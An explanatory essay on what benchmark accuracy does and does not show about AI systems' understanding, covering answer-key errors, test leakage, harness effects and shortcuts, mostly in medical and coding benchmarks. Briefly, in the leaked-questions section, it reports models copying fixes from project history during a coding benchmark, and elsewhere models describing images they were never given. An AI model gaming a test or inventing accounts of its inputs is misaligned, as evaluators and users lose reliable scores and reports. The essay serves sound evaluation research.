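# Whether accuracy can show that an AI system understands or tracks truth

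## What an accuracy score says and what people conclude from it

Accuracy is the share of test questions for which an AI system gives the answer the test counts as correct. Developers publish it when they release a system, and buyers and journalists use it to compare systems. People commonly conclude from a high score that the system knows its subject, understands it, or deserves trust. Whether accuracy can support such conclusions is partly a question about measurement, like those psychologists have long asked about intelligence tests. It is also a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and how it differs from a lucky guess.

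According to Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, a model called Darwin got the first perfect score on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, in September 2026. Darwin was made by OpenEvidence, which offers a search engine and chatbot for doctors. In an earlier press release announcing the first score above 90% on the exam, the company's founder, Daniel Nadler, argued that even single points matter. He said that each extra point stands for several more correct answers, each correct answer corresponds to some medical knowledge, and that knowledge "could translate into life or death for a patient" if doctors use the system at work. Nadler may be right at every step, but the exam score establishes only that the system answered more questions correctly.

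### The score itself

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its usual parts: a problem that states what the system has to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Developers keep the evaluation portion, or held-out test set, out of the training material so that a system cannot pass by having seen the answers.

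The arrangement grew out of a funding problem. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system", and AI researchers went on making similarly ambitious promises and failing to keep them. In the late 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency that paid for much of this work, turned to shared data and scoring on unseen cases to find out whether anyone was making progress.

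The answer key is the list of answers that a test counts as correct. For a test of *n* questions, write *f(xᵢ)* for the system's answer to question *i* and *yᵢ* for the answer in the key. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Here is a test of ten questions:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
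|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | B | D | A | A | C | B | D | C | A | B |
| System | B | D | A | C | C | B | D | C | A | B |

Nine of the ten answers match the key, so accuracy is 90%. Accuracy measures agreement with the key, which may be wrong. If a panel of doctors reviewed question 4 and found that the system's answer, C, was right, the system would have lost a point for a correct answer. If the key were wrong on question 7, where the system agrees with it, the system would have earned a point for a false answer. Accuracy also doesn't measure how the system arrived at its answers or how much harm a wrong one would do.

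### From the score to trust

Now take a medical system that scores 95%. The figure is realistic. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen current models, and the best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, each got 94.7% on MedQA, where a human candidate passes with 60%. MedQA has 1,273 test questions, so 95% means about 1,209 right and 64 wrong. People use a result like this to support a series of claims, each more ambitious than the one before:

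1. The system answered 95% of these questions correctly.
2. It would answer about 95% of similar questions correctly.
3. It is reliable in use: it tends to give correct answers across the cases that doctors or patients will bring to it.
4. It tracks the truth: it gives its answers because they are true, and would answer differently if the facts were different.
5. It understands medicine.
6. It deserves trust, so that a doctor would do well to act on its advice.

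The opening claim needs only a sound answer key. Extending it to similar questions requires the assumptions that Freiesleben and Zezulka set out for any inference from a sample: the system has not learned from the test questions, the questions are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Judging whether there are enough is easy. On 1,273 questions, chance moves a score of 95% by little more than a point either way, whereas a score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 60% and 98%. Judging which questions are similar is much harder. Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested their models on MedBullets, a set of clinical cases written for people preparing for the same licensing exam. Every model did worse there than on MedQA, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. The top two models both fell from 94.7%, one to 87.8% and the other to 89.1%.

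Reliability in use also depends on the people using the system. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran an experiment close to the running case. They gave ten written medical scenarios directly to three language models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 adults in the UK worked through the same scenarios, some with help from one of the models and others, the control group, with whatever they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Users also passed over correct suggestions. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting information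 from patients, so 34.5% can't be taken as a figure for current systems. But for any system, the inference from test accuracy to reliability in use lacks the same premise, which *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) locates in the examiner's work of gathering and ordering the facts before the model sees them.

Patient records support the same conclusion. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) matched MedQA questions with real cases whose answers depended on the same drug or diagnosis, ten cases per question. GPT-4 got 71% on the exam questions and 28% on the real cases. It got 29% on the real cases whose matching exam question it had answered correctly, so a correct exam answer made a correct clinical answer hardly more likely. The method is more useful than the figures, because GPT-4 too is an old model,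 it often gave no answer to the real notes, and the matching was rough, as the paper acknowledges.

Even if a system is reliable, its accuracy score doesn't show whether it tracks the truth. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a model can reach the correct option by reasoning through the case, recognising the answer among the options, or remembering the question from its training, and it gets the same mark each way. The answer depends on the patient only when the model reasons through the case. To find out whether it does, someone has to change the facts and see whether the answer changes, which is the idea behind Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of open models on the Spanish exam for hospital posts, did something similar with images. It reports that accuracy stayed the same when the researchers withheld the clinical image or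 swapped it for another. The written part of a question may already settle the answer, in which case a system loses nothing by ignoring the image. Still, a correct answer to a question with a scan is not evidence that the system read the scan.

In the same study, the models gave a clinically unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option in between 13% and 38% of their correct answers. An examiner who heard a student reason this way would give the mark but still have some doubts about the student's understanding. To infer understanding from the score, one needs a premise about what understanding is and another that models don't produce correct answers of this kind without it.

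Trusting a model's answer requires still more evidence. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, imagine a doctor with a perplexing case and a model that has scored 95% on a diagnosis benchmark. The score is an average over many questions, but she has to decide about one patient. The model's record on relevantly similar patients would help her, but which patients are relevantly similar depends on what disease this one has, which is what she is asking the model. She also needs to know what kinds of errors the model makes. Fortune (2026) described a study by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere who ran 1,100 real cases through current medical AI systems and found that 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions, things the system should have raised and did not. A question with four options and one right answer cannot record an omission.

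The claims do not form a ladder on which each rung includes the ones below. A system might understand cardiology and be unreliable in the hands of people who leave out their symptoms. It might also be reliable within some range without understanding anything. This matters when different people supply the evidence for different claims. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, states the problem as a principle:

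$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Good evidence for each of two inferences isn't necessarily good evidence for the two in sequence. A developer may show that a model does well on exam questions, and a hospital may show that its doctors work well with a product built on that model. Both studies can be sound even if the exam result contributes nothing to the hospital's conclusion, because the hospital tested doctors using the product, on different cases. Reynolds gives an example from law, where vendors advertised that their research tools were free of invented material because of how the tools were built. A later evaluation found such material in answers to more than 17% of queries.

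### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a test score. On the account that Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt from educational testing, it makes no sense to ask whether MedQA is valid, full stop. One can only ask whether a given conclusion from a MedQA score is. They write this as

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where *M* is the measured score, *A* the further assumptions and *I* the inference. Anyone who makes the inference has to say what *A* contains and produce evidence for it. If the evidence falls short, the remedy is to draw a more modest conclusion.

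One example is ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. So the original scores were decent evidence that one model was better than another, but poor evidence of how often either would be right about a new photograph.

With human candidates, much of *A* needs no separate argument. Examiners have refined the medical licensing exam over decades of watching human performance, and Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that it serves the same purpose for language models. Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models produce their answers through many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, which makes it risky to infer one ability from another. They explain that the inference is tempting because human abilities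 tend to occur together. Someone who can explain a disease can usually also diagnose it and predict its course, so showing one of these abilities is fair evidence of the others.

More questions of the same kind won't necessarily help. Reynolds borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined until later. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, 1,209 correct answers fit "good at medicine" and "good at four-option questions about tidy case descriptions" equally well, and so would another thousand correct answers to questions from the same source.

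### What 445 benchmarks measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviewed whether people who build benchmarks make clear what conclusion they have in mind. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. The researchers then used a language model to remove off-topic papers, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers checked those by hand. They kept 445 papers, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and reported how language models did on it.

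To assess construct validity, a reviewer recorded what ability each paper's designers wanted to measure, what task they chose to represent it, how they scored the task, and what they claimed based on the results. Construct validity is the validity of conclusions about things nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or intelligence. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and an answer earns a point only if it exactly matches the key.

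Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of abilities whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness". So only about two benchmarks in five had a definition that experts broadly accept. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest cannot tell from the paper whether a two-point lead is more than luck. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what its designers intended, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

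The percentages are approximate. Where two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.524, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A score can still be correct when a definition is missing, but readers then have to decide what it shows, and they tend to interpret it generously. The reviewers say GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but that problems arise when people extend "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

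### What understanding might be

Most philosophers who write about understanding take it to be some grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, but they disagree about what that grasp consists in. Queloz and Beckmann sort the main accounts by the questions a doctor might ask about a model that has diagnosed an underactive thyroid.

James Woodward, Michael Strevens and others defend causal accounts, on which understanding something means knowing what would happen if things changed. The model would have to predict correctly how the patient's fatigue would change if the hormone level rose. Alison Hills and Henk de Regt emphasize abilities, such as explaining why the patient is tired and applying that explanation to a patient unlike any in the textbook. For Catherine Elgin and Jonathan Kvanvig, understanding means seeing connections, so the diagnosis should fit with what the model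 says about complications and treatment. For Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, it means bringing many cases under a few rules rather than memorizing each one.

A table that listed all 1,273 MedQA questions with their keyed answers would score 100% and meet none of these standards. Nobody thinks current models are such tables, but the example shows that a perfect score is possible without understanding, whichever account of understanding one prefers.

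### Can AI systems understand, and does it matter?

Queloz and Beckmann find three attitudes in the debate over whether language models understand. Some writers apply words like "understand" to the models without qualification. Others, the "deflationists", hold that the models do not understand anything and that people should describe them in mathematical or statistical terms, as programs that match patterns in text. The "indifferentists" think that if the answers are good, it does not matter how the system got them. This third view is more common in practice than in print.

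Opinion differs by profession. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about a hundred people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, on the related question of whether language models know things. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. Both groups were more favourable to the idea that such models could know things in theory. Some of the disagreement is about what "know" means. The researchers got three answers from a small version of Llama 3: platypuses are mammals, mammals do not lay eggs, and platypuses lay eggs. The model does not know that platypuses are mammals under a strict definition of knowledge, which requires consistent beliefs, but it does under a looser one, which requires only that a belief lead to mostly correct predictions on relevant matters.

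Queloz and Beckmann reject all three attitudes. They object that the first relies on the everyday concept of understanding, which carries assumptions about human minds that don't transfer to language models. They reply to the deflationists that "pattern matching" describes good and absurd diagnoses equally well, and the doctor needs to tell them apart. Once she asks for pattern matching that follows the causes of the disease rather than the wording of the case notes, she is in effect asking about understanding. Queloz and Beckmann say the indifferentists overlook that she has to decide before she knows whether the answer is good.

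An indifferentist can fairly reply that the doctor can't directly observe her colleagues' understanding either. She trusts them because they have been right before, over years, with real patients rather than cases written for an exam. This is still an argument from performance, but it rests on much more than a 95% score on MedQA.

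## Checking the score before drawing anything from it

The most modest conclusion to draw from an accuracy score is that the system would do about as well on new questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this a generalization inference. The observed score serves as an estimate of the expected score, the average the system would get on an unlimited supply of such questions. As already mentioned, this requires that the questions be independent of the model, that they be drawn independently from one population, and that there be enough of them. Most larger conclusions depend on this one. If the medical system that scored 95% would get 80% on next year's questions, nobody should cite the 95% as evidence that it understands medicine.

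The three conditions don't require correct answer keys, because the observed score and the expected score both compare the system's answers with the keys, right or wrong. If 3% of the keys in the test are wrong, about 3% of the keys to fresh questions from the same source will be wrong too, so the score will still predict how often the system agrees with the keys. To forecast how often the system will be right, we need a fourth condition, that the keys are correct.

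*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) distinguishes statistical errors, which follow a known distribution, from systematic errors, which include everything else. The chance selection of test questions causes statistical error, which a longer test reduces. Wrong answer keys and leaked questions cause systematic errors. Making the test ten times as long with questions from the same source wouldn't reduce these, because the same share of questions would be leaked or have wrong keys.

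A score supports forecasts only about tasks of the same kind as those tested, and that kind can be narrow. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the 500 programming tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified for the research institute Epoch AI, found that they are mostly simple bug fixes, all in Python, in open-source projects that models have already learned well. A high score therefore supports a forecast about similar fixes, but not about designing a new program inside a company's private code. Likewise, a score of 95% on a medical exam is a forecast for that exam's mix of questions, which may include very few about a rare disease.

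### Sampling error

For a system that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 95% on 500 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 93.1% to 96.9%. Halving its width takes four times as many questions.

Comparing two systems is harder, because both scores are uncertain. In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. If the two scores came from separate samples of 500 tasks, the margin of error on their difference would be about 5 points, so a 6-point gain would only just exceed what luck could produce. Both systems attempted the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task would usually give a narrower margin, but the two overall percentages aren't enough to do that.

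The formula fails for a perfect score, where it gives a margin of zero. If a system's true error rate is *e*, its probability of making no errors on *n* questions is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. Darwin's perfect score on the 1,273 questions of MedQA is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.24%, or one wrong answer in 425.

All of this assumes that the questions are independent, and often they are not. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from just 12 projects, and a model that handles one project's code well will tend to do well on all of that project's tasks. With about 42 tasks per project, even a weak correlation of 0.05 between results on tasks from the same project would mean the benchmark gives only as much information as about 165 independent tasks. The margin on a score of 95% would grow from 1.9 points to 3.3. The 0.05 is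 only an illustration, but any positive correlation within groups would widen the margin.

### Guessing

On questions with four options, a system that knows nothing gets about 25% by picking at random. Suppose that it knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Then its score *s* will be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, and solving for *k* gives

$$k = \frac{4s - 1}{3}$$

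The correction lowers a score of 95% to 93.3%, and the 60% that a human candidate needs on MedQA to 46.7%. It lowers low scores more than high ones. It doesn't change the ranking of systems if they all answer every question, so it is mainly useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options.

The assumption behind it is crude. A system that can rule out two options has an even chance on the remaining two, and the formula then gives it credit for knowledge it doesn't have. A system with a firm misconception may do worse than chance, because examiners write wrong options to attract people with that misconception. So the corrected figure is a rough one. (Whether a test should deduct marks for wrong guesses is a different question, about what the scoring rewards.)

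### Wrong answer keys

Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 answer keys in a multiple-choice test are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly scores 97%. A system that scores 99% matches 990 keys, and since only 970 are correct, it must have given the same wrong answer as the key at least 20 times. It ranks above the perfect system because it reproduces errors. The key may have been in its training data, or the system may make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key, which is a particular risk when that was another model. For less accurate systems, wrong keys mostly lower the score. A system that is right 90% of the time would score a little over 87% on this test.

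How common are wrong answer keys? Programming benchmarks use automated tests as the key. Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives the model a bug report and the code as it stood before programmers fixed the bug. The model writes its own fix without seeing the tests, and it gets the point only if the fix passes all of them. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 to repair an earlier one, and it checked the tasks carefully. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

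OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second round of checks. The company took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). Most often, the tests required details missing from the bug report. One task's tests require a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix fails if the function has any other name. Other tests checked for extra features. For example, one bug report described a single problem, but its tests came from a fix for three.

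The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with. But even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, about 16% of the 500 are flawed. That is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, as it notes in *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on its own runs of the benchmark, which it now labels "Flawed". If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks by fair means, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Some of the 82 are just very difficult, so that limit isn't exact, but better programming could have raised the scores of models near it only a little.

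The audit would also have missed most tasks whose tests are so lax that a half-finished fix passes, because the engineers reviewed only o3's failures and o3 would rarely fail such tasks. Similarly, examiners who recheck only the questions on which a good system disagrees with the answer key will miss any wrong answer in the key that the system also gave.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then examined that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports on the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the tasks, a researcher made the final decision, and 200 were confirmed as broken. A separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. The engineers named lax tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for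 the agents. In one task, the instructions showed one space at the start of a line, but the tests required two. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

If 249 of the 731 tasks are broken, the model with the best pass rate must have passed at least 105 of them, though OpenAI doesn't say so. Its rate of 80.3% is about 587 passes, and only 482 tasks are sound. (On the agents' lower count of broken tasks, it passed at least 56.) Lax tests can explain at most 69 of the 105, so at least 36 passes must have been on tasks with some other fault, such as tests that require details the instructions leave out. A model might pass such a task by guessing well from the surrounding code or because it had seen the original fix.

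### Leaked questions

If a share *c* of the questions leaked into a system's training material, and the system gets all of those right, then

$$\text{score} = c + (1 - c)\,a$$

where *a* is its accuracy on questions it has not seen. With 20% of the questions leaked and a true accuracy of 70%, the score is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70, or 76%. Leakage on this scale matters less for very high scores. A system that scores 95% on a test with 20% leaked questions would still get about 94% on new ones. For leakage to lift a 70% system to 95%, more than four-fifths of the test would have to leak.

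Outsiders seldom know *c*, because developers of leading models don't publish their training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models for prior exposure to SWE-bench Verified: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solutions and up to 15 turns to elicit details of each task. A judge model graded how much detail the responses contained, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models revealed details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a bug report and its fix from only the task's identification number.

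OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a setting that the bug report did not specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled which version of the software had introduced that setting.

This is good evidence that models from three companies had seen part of the test. We can't calculate *c* from it, because OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had seen. The company says that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, and that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure. The first claim is plausible, especially for tasks that nobody could pass without inside knowledge. It's still unclear how much of the recent gain came from exposure.

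Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to estimate leakage in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The six models they used, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old. In their first experiment, they searched the web for 513 of the questions. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% qualified. Taking that as *c*, a reported score of 74% would correspond to about 70% on unseen questions. Their own estimate of the gain from leakage is also about 4 points, but they did not measure it. They multiplied the accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4, without comparing how the models did on flagged and unflagged questions.

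In a second, more direct experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other MMLU questions, first in different words and then with the main subject described rather than named. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. A system that had memorized the wording would show such a drop, but so would one that had not if the new versions were harder or less clear. The indirect questions do add a step, since the system has to work out what the description refers to. The results also vary a good deal, and two models, including GPT-4o, which had done the rewriting, did better on the reworded questions than on the originals. The paper's breakdown by subject gives the original average as 66.0%, which would make the drop on the indirect questions 11.5 points instead of 7.

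In their third experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar hid part of a question and asked the models to restore it. They conclude that 72.5% of the questions show signs of memorization, but that estimate is much too high. In one version, the model had to supply a missing word, and they compare its success with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary. Anyone who knows English can do far better than that on a sentence they have never seen. The better evidence is that models reproduced a hidden *wrong* option exactly in 14.2% of cases. Even then, some options are easy to guess, such as the fourth when the other three are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true".

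DeepSeek-R1's results are especially suspect. It got 29.2% on the original questions, which falls below 6% after correcting for guessing, and it restored no word or option exactly. A fault in collecting the model's answers seems more likely than the paper's explanation, an unusual kind of memory.

A test can also lose its independence even if no question leaks. Scorzato points out that if engineers have read about results on a dataset before designing a system, the dataset has influenced the design, and strictly they should not test the system on it. Choosing among versions by their test scores also creates dependence. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 95%, tests them all on the same 500 questions and publishes the best result. If the versions made their errors independently, the published score would be nearly 97% on average. Real versions of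 one model share many errors, so the gain would be smaller. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this kind of dependence need not ruin the inference, but it may make the margin of error much wider.

Finally, a system may find the answers during the test. According to the news site The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' change history. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off network access and deletes the part of the history that contains the human fix. The same model could score higher if that history were left in place.

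### The model and its test setup

A model's score can depend heavily on the test setup. The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to the developer's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The score is based on how many moves a model needs compared with people, so it isn't strictly accuracy, but accuracy can depend on the setup in the same way.

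The difference lies in the harness, the software that shows the model each position, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write down. The adapted harness also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives figures for an earlier model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

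| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 24 points with the standard harness, but by almost nothing with the harness that kept its earlier reasoning available. Someone who had seen only the standard results might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the model needs a great deal of thought to play these games.

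OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had raised the issue in July. It explains that the official harness of the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

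OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but its argument is sound, since these are the settings people get when they use its products. ARC Prize also had a good reason for its choice, because a plain harness makes weaknesses easier to see and tests all models under the same conditions. The two setups measure different things. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepted general-purpose settings open to all customers. The Decoder quotes him as saying that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", which he can live with if developers clearly report the settings and the cost.

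Without that information, comparisons easily go wrong. With the standard harness, Faisal gives 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing Fable's 81.2% with Astra's 100% would reverse the order, because the 100% came from a different setup. Comparisons over time have the same problem. Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified setup in February 2026 and raised the limits on how much text a model could process. Scores rose significantly when it retested the same models, and its main chart now leaves out the older results.

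For a buyer, the relevant setup is the one that comes with the product. If a medical model scored 95% with a search tool and the hospital's version has none, the hospital does not yet have a score for the system it is buying.

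## Ruling out shortcuts behind a high score

Suppose a system scores 95% on a benchmark with no errors in its answer key and no leaked questions, and would score 95% again on fresh questions from the same source. We still wouldn't know how the system gets its answers. It may know the subject, or it may rely on a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the test but isn't what makes the answer right.

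Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. Systems that match the key on every question of a four-option test could answer ten further questions in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different ways, and the test score doesn't show which set of answers a given system would give. Most of these sets are absurd, and the problem comes from the few that training could easily produce.

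Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found good examples of shortcuts in ConceptARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids showing a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. The models received each grid as rows of digits, with one digit per colour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead ranked the shapes by size, broke ties by the digit of their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fits all the example pairs but gives the wrong answer for the new grid.

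In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead picked the second-lowest of the digits that occur least often. That rule also fits the examples and happens to give the right answer. A grader who saw only the final grids would mark Gemini wrong and Claude right, although both had found an unintended rule.

### Block's machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their performance in an "imitation game", hoping to avoid arguments about whether they can really think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't, that is evidence of the machine's intelligence, whatever it is made of.

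In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block challenged Turing's test with an imaginary machine that would pass it just by looking up replies. Its makers have written down a sensible reply for every possible point in a conversation of limited length. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. Any intelligence in the replies belongs to the people who wrote them. If Block is right, good conversation can't prove intelligence by itself, because intelligence also depends on how the machine produces its replies.

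The usual objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Gilestro points out in *The Mimicry Trap* that the table would be larger than the observable universe. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ different conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So a real machine that passes a demanding version of the test must be doing more than lookup. Gilestro applies similar reasoning to language models. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and its training text was 30 to 100 times larger, so the model can't have stored all of it, though he acknowledges that it can still have stored parts.

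A lookup table has to cover only a benchmark's own questions to score highly on it. A table of the MedQA questions and their keyed answers would fit in a few megabytes. A system that has memorised nothing from the test may still rely on a cue to the correct answer, which takes up less space than a table and also works on new questions.

### Understanding that makes no observable difference

Some people accept everything that a system can do and still say that it lacks real understanding. Gilestro argues that this explains nothing. Let *B* be the system's behaviour, *M* what researchers find inside it, and *E* the hidden ingredient that supposedly makes understanding real. In simplified form, his argument is that if *E* makes no difference to what anyone should expect to observe, then

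$$P(B, M \mid E) = P(B, M \mid \text{not } E)$$

and no observation can make *E* more or less likely. People who believe in such an ingredient will end up with whatever opinion of the machine they began with. Gilestro compares them to Thomas Jefferson, who found no technical fault in the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston, but denied that she was a poet. It is hard to imagine a poem that would have changed his mind. Electrons are unobservable too, but physicists can say what would be different without them.

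The argument works against a hidden ingredient of this kind. It doesn't justify crediting Block's machine with understanding, because anyone who opened the machine would find the table, and Gilestro himself wants evidence about mechanisms to count alongside behaviour. It doesn't answer objections about shortcuts either, because shortcuts have effects that people can check from the outside. Gilestro says sceptics should specify in advance what result would change their minds. Someone who suspects a shortcut can do that by naming the cue, removing it and predicting that the score will fall.

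### Answering without the image

*The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when many groups trained models to detect the disease in chest X-rays. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues showed that models with leading benchmark scores were often detecting features of particular hospitals, such as medical devices in the images. If most of the Covid images in a dataset come from one hospital and most of the others come from elsewhere, anything that identifies the hospital predicts the diagnosis. This is also true of held-out images from the same hospitals, so a model can correctly label a patient as having Covid without detecting signs of the disease.

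In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, three of them medical, without providing the images or videos or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They also tended to describe the missing images in detail, so a convincing description of a scan is not evidence that a model has looked at one.

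Some of the accuracy that remains when the images are removed is luck. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 got 65.5% with the images and 43.9% without. It kept two-thirds of its score, but only about half of its advantage over random guessing, which would get 20%. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that a text-only model got 55.3% of 2,548 questions about chest X-rays right. The same correction matters here, because nearly three-quarters of those questions ask whether some finding is present, and random guessing would get about half of such questions right.

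Asadi and colleagues also say that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than from the images. Their own result for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM contradicts this. The model scored 37.9% without the images and 77.8% with them, so the images contributed slightly more than half of its accuracy.

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the benchmark's public training questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Leakage is an unlikely explanation, because the original model came out a year before the benchmark. The wording of the questions evidently contains cues to the answers, and the held-out questions contain the same cues because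 the same process produced them. The radiologists had not practised on half a million of these questions, as the model had, so the comparison doesn't measure medical skill. But the result shows that a score can reliably predict performance on new questions from the same source without being evidence that the system can read an X-ray.

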